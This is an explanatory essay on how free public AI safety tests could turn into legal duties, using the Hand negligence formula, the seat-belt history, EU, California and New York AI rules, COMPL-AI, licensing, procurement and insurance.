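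### The tugboats and the weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the American east coast when a gale struck, and each lost a barge. The Weather Bureau broadcast two forecasts a day from Arlington, and several other tows had taken shelter after hearing one. Both tugs had radios, but these were the masters' own sets and didn't work.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not supplying working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied them to its tugs, but Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He found no custom either way, so he didn't need to overrule one, though lawyers often describe the case as doing so.

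The forecasts were free, and a tug owner needed only a receiver that was cheap and "reasonably reliable if kept up". A developer is in a similar position when a public institute releases a safety test, because the developer pays only for the staff and computers to run the test.

But Hand also had to decide whether a radio would have made any difference. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sheltered if he had heard the evening forecast. Someone suing an AI developer would likewise have to show that the test would have revealed the fault and that a careful developer would have acted on the result. That may be hard to prove if experts disagree about what a bad score means.

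### When a precaution is owed

Hand put the reasoning into algebra 15 years later, in a case about a barge called the *Anna C*. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reduced the damages that the barge's owner could recover. A precaution is owed, he reasoned, when

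B < P × L

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $200 million, so the expected loss is $2 million. A test that would certainly prevent the accident costs $5 million to build in-house. The developer has no duty to use that test, because it costs more than the expected loss. Then a public institute releases a free version that costs $1 million to adopt. This is less than the expected loss, so the developer now has a duty to use the test, even though the risk of an accident is the same.

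If the free test would prevent the accident only half the time, it would save $1 million on average, exactly what it costs. So a weak test may not create a duty even when it is cheap.

The formula resembles the condition for adopting a free tool, *c′* < *b* < *c*, except that *L* includes harm to strangers, while *b* counts only what the company itself gains from safety. Developer C values a test at just $100,000. Before the release, it could skip the test without being negligent. Afterwards, skipping it exposes the company to an expected $2 million in damages. The lower cost of testing has therefore raised *b*, and paying $1 million to run the test makes sense.

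That calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins. If the company had to pay only 30% of the expected loss as damages, skipping the test would cost it $600,000 in damages and $100,000 in lost benefit. The total of $700,000 is still less than $1 million. A very large disaster could also cause more harm than the company's assets could cover.

Courts rarely have numbers like these. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they mostly compare a company's behaviour with its industry's best practices. A free test might therefore have little legal effect until several developers have adopted it, even if Hand's formula justifies using it from the first day.

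### How a published test reaches a courtroom

A plaintiff could use a free test as evidence that a precaution was available. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined how courts use technical standards in a fairly small set of reported cases. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to lose one. Lawfare, a legal publication, gives non-compliance more weight, describing it as strong evidence of negligence.

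Courts trust standards more when they reflect tested, stable engineering practice. To present a new AI benchmark to a jury, a party would probably need an expert who could explain why it suited the particular model and danger. Without that explanation, a court might not let the expert testify about the benchmark, even if it was popular.

Release dates could also matter. Courts distinguish between what an industry knew and expected at a given time and what it could feasibly have done. In some cases a later standard can show that an earlier precaution was feasible. A public test with a reliable date makes feasibility easier to prove, just as a dated publication helps prove prior art.

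The early history of X-rays suggests that litigation can make people adopt a new tool. When X-rays appeared in the 1890s, many doctors regarded them as a toy, but courts soon began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in malpractice cases. Hurwitz and Lu cite advice from the time that surgeons use X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves.

AI lawsuits may take longer to turn free tools into obligations, because companies can settle before a higher court rules. In May 2025, a court allowed key claims to proceed in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a death linked to its chatbot. Reports in January 2026 said the company had agreed to settle that case and several related ones.

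Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability is inadequate for the most advanced AI and in some respects makes matters worse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A free test could have this effect, since a developer that runs it and gets an alarming result has created a document that a victim's lawyer can use, while one that never runs it can say it didn't know. *The T.J. Hooper* partly answers this problem, because the tug owner was liable for not knowing the forecast. But a developer could still choose a mild test over a severe one.

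### The three-point seat belt

Volvo began fitting the three-point seat belt, which crosses the lap and chest, in 1959. It let other carmakers use the patent for free. If removing the licence fee were enough to spread the design, they should have adopted it quickly.

US law did not require three-point seat belts until the 1974 models, about 15 years after Volvo opened its patent. American carmakers had made simple lap belts standard in front seats in 1964, after several states began to require them. From 1968, federal rules required lap belts in every seat and shoulder belts in the front of most cars, but carmakers could supply these as two separate belts rather than as a single three-point belt.

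This was partly because the patent was only a small part of the cost. A carmaker still had to buy and install the belts in every car, and Hurwitz and Lu note that manufacturers called safety features such as seat belts impractical or unnecessary. The courts also put little pressure on carmakers. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker had no duty to design its cars to protect people in a collision. Congress passed a national car safety law the same year.

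The open patent may still have helped the regulators. Volvo's American patent, granted in 1962, would normally have lasted until 1979. If Volvo had kept it closed, the 1974 requirement would have forced competitors to pay for a licence or design around the patent, giving them a much better argument against the rule. This is a guess, but free certificates seem to have helped browser makers demand encryption in a similar way.

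Many people didn't wear the seat belts in their cars. Surveys in American cities found that about 14% of drivers wore them in 1983. New York's law requiring people to wear belts, the first in the country, took effect at the end of 1984, and many other states followed. By 1987, about 42% of drivers wore belts. Requiring developers to run a safety test could fail in the same way as requiring cars to have belts, unless the rule also covers what developers do with the results.

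### What the EU, California and New York require

None of the three main sets of rules for advanced AI names a particular open tool. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art" (quoted in Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). A free test that many developers and governments use is a natural candidate for such a tool, but the Act leaves the choice open.

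The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to fully assess serious risks at least before they put a model on the EU market, and to run lighter tests throughout the model's life. They must often use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code also encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure to save money.

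Under this wording, if a public institute releases a free test that is clearly better than existing ones, the test may raise the state of the art for every company that signed the code, without anyone amending it. A developer's secret test would have less effect, because regulators and competitors might not know about it.

Running a free test wouldn't be enough, because the code requires strong elicitation, meaning a serious attempt to find out the most a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the methods, including better prompts, extra computing time, software tools and additional training. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking challenges on its first attempt and 60% when it has tools and several attempts. A developer that reported 20% would have used the free test but missed most of the danger.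 The developer still has to pay for the extra work, which may cost more than building the test did.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An open framework could make these evaluations cheaper because evaluators can reuse the developer's setup.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. If companies sign and follow the code, regulators assume they comply with the AI Act, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a "presumption of conformity". Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in another way. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's requirements still apply to Meta.

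The main change in 2026 is that the EU can now enforce these requirements. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including for not following their own frameworks.

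That last provision can turn a free test into an obligation. If a developer's framework promises to run a particular public test before each release, the state could fine it for skipping the test. xAI's policy, for example, names WMDP and MASK. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. It can also avoid the risk of a fine by describing its tests vaguely, so the law may discourage the specific promises that would make it most useful.

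AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes an earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act that would have required written safety protocols before a developer released a model and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects testing.

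### COMPL-AI

An engineer can't tell what to measure from a broad legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy". COMPL-AI, a free test suite from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, is an attempt to supply those measurements for the EU AI Act. Guldimann and colleagues started with six ethical principles in the Act, worked out which technical requirements follow from each, and matched these with existing tests where they could.

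For example, the Act requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 short scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them misleading, and measures how often the model correctly denies being human. It tests robustness by giving a model ordinary knowledge questions, then repeating them with spelling mistakes, dialect or different wording.

Some requirements had no good test. The Act calls for AI systems to be explainable, but Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure whether a language model's explanations were true. They also left out corrigibility, which in the Act means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results.

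The COMPL-AI suite was run on 12 models. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with fairness. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none fully complied with the EU AI Act's requirements, but that verdict depends on COMPL-AI's own interpretation of the law. The suite has no official status. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* advertises that the EU's AI Office "welcomed" it, which is much weaker than approval.

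COMPL-AI's developers have since rebuilt it on Inspect, so a British government tool now supports a test suite for European law. They are also working on support for the code of practice's safety chapter. The project page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI lists 27 tests, nine of which measure general abilities such as mathematics and programming. None is designed to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the main risks the safety chapter addresses. A developer could therefore score very well on COMPL-AI and still be far from meeting the code.

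### Conditions attached to the gift

A funder could also write obligations into the tool's licence. The best-known example, a copyleft licence, lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who distribute a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, works this way.

Copyleft licences would do little to make developers safer. A developer that improves a copyleft test and runs it only on its own computers hasn't distributed it, so it can keep the improvements private. A stricter copyleft licence, the AGPL, also covers modified programs that people use over a network, but a developer's private testing usually wouldn't count as such use. These licences cover the sharing of code and don't require a company to publish its scores or repair its models.

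Even so, copyleft can put companies off. Google forbids its staff to use AGPL software because doing so could force the company to release its own code. COMPL-AI uses the permissive Apache licence, which lets companies keep their changes private. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Anyone who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses their own patent licence for it.

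A licence could require users to publish their results. But a tool with that condition might no longer count as open source, and the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to avoid it.

The HapMap project tried to attach conditions to its data. From 2003, researchers who wanted the detailed genetic data had to click to accept a licence. They promised not to use patents to restrict others' access to the data, and to share it only with people who had accepted the same terms. The organisers worried that companies would combine the public data with their own and patent the result.

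The licence kept the data out of other public databases, because those databases couldn't make all their users accept it. The project dropped the licence in December 2004. By then it had released enough data to make the important patterns public, which made such patents harder to get, so the licence was no longer worth keeping. An AI safety dataset with similar terms couldn't go into a library such as Inspect Evals unless every user of the library accepted those terms.

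Conditions on funding are easier to enforce because the funder can withhold something the recipient wants. The Bermuda Principles worked largely for this reason. A government could require developers that receive research grants or time on a public supercomputer to run certain tests and publish the results. This would work better on smaller developers, since the largest may turn down the support.

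Governments also have influence as customers. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the US government, to set safety standards for those cars. The standards applied to 1967 models and covered features such as seat-belt anchorages and padded dashboards. They became a basis for the first national standards for all cars.

A government could likewise refuse to buy an AI model without results from a published test. If the contract were worth $5 million in profit, even Developer C would pay $1 million to run the test. Competitors would face the same requirement and couldn't easily call it unfair if the test was free to obtain. But a developer that doesn't sell to governments could ignore the requirement, and governments may want the best model badly enough to make exceptions.

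### Insurance that pays for research

Insurers can require precautions too. Some refuse to insure companies against hacking unless staff use a second form of identification to log in. An insurer could also require a free safety test, and it could lose money if the test was useless.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophic risks. They couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover, so the developers would be under pressure to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.

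A single insurer covering every leading developer would have a good reason to fund shared safety research, because it would pay for every accident and benefit from every improvement. If several insurers competed and one paid for a better test, its rivals could use the results to make their own customers safer without contributing. Insurers told Trout that policies of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the amount insured. At 6%, five policies of $2 billion each would bring in $600 million in premiums, and 5% of that would provide $30 million for research.

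After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant owners set up an institute that inspects plants and collects best practices. They also formed a mutual insurer that requires its customers to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to help set premiums.

The insurer might not publish its research, since it could share it privately with all its customers. Smaller developers outside the scheme would then get nothing. The insurer would also have little reason to fund entirely new approaches to AI that didn't make its customers' current models safer.

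### When the free test becomes the maximum

An obligation to use a free test could make a careful developer less careful. Suppose one developer has its own test, which catches 80% of dangerous faults, and another doesn't test at all. A regulator then accepts a free test that catches 60%. The second developer now catches 60% of faults, but the first may drop its expensive test and catch only 60% too. Whether people are safer overall depends on how dangerous each developer's models are.

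Negligence law offers some protection against this, because courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as a complete defence. Legislatures can weaken that protection. In Michigan, for example, companies that meet certain standards are presumed not to be liable. Trout warns that a single insurer could also prefer a low standard if its customers are liable only for negligence. A higher standard would make more of their accidents negligent, so the insurer would pay more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

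Regulators can reduce the danger by treating a free test as a minimum, or by specifying how many faults a company must catch and letting it choose the test. The EU code moves towards this by requiring "at least" the state of the art. It also recognises alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient, so a developer with a better private test doesn't have to abandon it.

Large companies may also influence the standard. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, one company's habits can easily become "industry practice". Companies and trade groups also lobby over the wording. A submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register called much of a draft of the code's safety requirements "overly prescriptive" and warned that they would lock in practices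 that were still changing. The objection could be a way to avoid stricter rules, but it is also reasonable in a field where tests quickly become outdated.

A test from a public institute gives regulators and courts something to compare with companies' own practices. Without such a test, a judge who suspects that the whole industry is lagging may have no evidence that anything better was available. In The T.J. Hooper, Judge Learned Hand had that evidence because one company supplied its tugs with radios.
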